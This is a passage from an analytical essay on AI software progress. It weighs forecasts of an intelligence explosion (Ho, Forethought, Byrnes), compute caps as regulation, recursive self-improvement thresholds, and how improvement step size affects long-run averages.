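But scale-dependence could also raise the forecast. Forethought suggests that each scale of computation may have its own pool of useful methods, which researchers can't find until they work at that scale. An explosion that began with training runs of 10^32 operations might then produce methods that nobody could have noticed at 10^27. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes the related point that when gains depend on scale, better methods may add more capability at a large fixed budget than at a small one. The case for lowering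 the forecast rests on experiments, though heavily extrapolated ones, and the case for raising it rests on how little anybody knows about larger budgets, so together they justify a wider range of forecasts more than a higher one.

Ho also considers correcting estimates of r that assume efficiency improved 3× a year, because his own best guess is 10×. If research effort grew as those estimates assume, this correction multiplies r by ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, which would almost exactly cancel Forethought's halving. But the two corrections aren't independent, because some of the 10× may come from growing computation. Ho came to think that an explosion was less likely than he had believed, but that limits on computation weren't strong enough to rule it out. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software in a single year at about 15%.

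Ho also describes ways around the limit. AI researchers might find a method that scales far better than the Transformer, or a great many methods that work equally well at any scale. They might also make better training data, such as practice tasks that reward a model for correct solutions. He suspects that the new methods would be hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them already. That is reasonable evidence that human researchers would struggle to find them, but weaker evidence that a much larger number of AI researchers would.

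All of this concerns the computation used in the final training run. Experiments need computation too, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds mixed evidence on whether that need limits progress. The limited data suggest that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it isn't clear that they do.

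*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how strong the loop is now. By its figures, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points have to make research about 2.7 times as productive, so the threshold is a productivity gain of roughly 15% a point. A rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports, is 9% a point and rising. These figures assume that a given percentage increase in research effort brings the same percentage increase in efficiency. If a fixed supply of computing power halved that return, the threshold would double to about 30% a point.

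The same study predicts "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of training more than others. Progress speeds up as those parts improve, then slows when the parts that AI doesn't help hold it back, as stacking did at the brickworks once molding got faster, or when the improved parts reach a limit, such as a chip's full capacity. A few months of accelerating progress would therefore be weak evidence that the acceleration will continue.

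Scale-dependence also changes what regulators can expect from a limit on computation. Forethought discusses a proposal to cap training runs at 10^24 operations, but notes that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the cap in five years would match a run with 243 times as much computation today. If the computation needed halved every 13 months instead, the multiple would be only about 24, so the cap would work for longer and there would be less need for the controversial step of restricting research. But a plan to let training runs grow while holding back better methods would be harder to carry out, because with enough computation even a badly built Transformer beats an LSTM so clearly that somebody would have found it.

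### Byrnes and sudden takeoff

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes uses the same record for a different forecast. He expects a new kind of AI to replace language models eventually, and wants to know how quickly it would go from first working to far surpassing people.

Byrnes contrasts two schools of thought. The first holds that people who try to do something in machine learning soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The second holds that there are a great many improvements to find, which take thousands of person-years and together change efficiency by orders of magnitude. If the first school is right, an early version of a new kind of AI would already be close to its full power. If the second is right, the new AI would start out very inefficient and improve over years, which would give other developers and governments time to react. Byrnes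 leans towards the first, and his estimate of a tenfold gain since the Transformer is small by the second school's standards.

The argument is unusual because its premise is that there are few small improvements and its conclusion is a sudden change. The change would be sudden because the new kind of AI would arrive in one step, with little left to add. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that even the best possible neural network may fall far short of what some other method could achieve with the same computation. Developers could therefore be close to the ceiling for one approach and far below the ceiling for the next.

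One of Byrnes's readers drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. If software improvements soon run out, AI researchers with fixed computation would soon exhaust them too, and takeoff would be slow until somebody built many more chips. Each inference follows from its own assumptions. The reader has in mind the present approach to AI, in which greater ability has needed more computation. Byrnes has in mind a future approach that needs very little computation to train and doesn't get its abilities from training data, so researchers could test and improve it quickly. He argues that these differences from language models strengthen his case, but they are also the assumptions his case mostly depends on, and the history of language models can't support them.

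The history is also ambiguous about speed. A tenfold gain over more than seven years suggests there was little to find, but not that people found it quickly. Another reader pointed to a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2 as fast as possible. The first twelve or so records brought larger gains than the later ones, but the later gains came at a steady pace. This looks more like improvements gradually running out than an early ceiling. Byrnes says such analogies aren't very strong evidence either way.

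### Average growth over long periods

Forecasts of the average yearly rate over many years hardly depend on step size, because lucky and unlucky periods tend to cancel out. The table gives the range within one standard deviation for the two fields that improve threefold a year.

| Length of forecast | 10% steps | Tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.7× to 3.3× a year | 1.8× to 5.0× a year |
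| 30 years | 2.8× to 3.2× | 2.2× to 4.0× |
| 100 years | 2.9× to 3.1× | 2.6× to 3.5× |

An economist estimating the average rate of progress over a century can largely ignore whether it comes from many small improvements or a few large ones, provided the underlying rate stays the same. That condition may not hold for AI, because the rate may depend on how fast computation grows and on who or what does the research.

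"Average" here also has to mean the average of the logarithm of the gains. Averaging the gains directly gives 3.2× after one year in the field with 10% steps and 73× in the field with tenfold steps, because a few years with several tenfold steps outweigh all the years with none. If the benefit or harm from AI rises in proportion to efficiency, the expected benefit or harm depends heavily on step size, even when both fields have the same average logarithmic growth.
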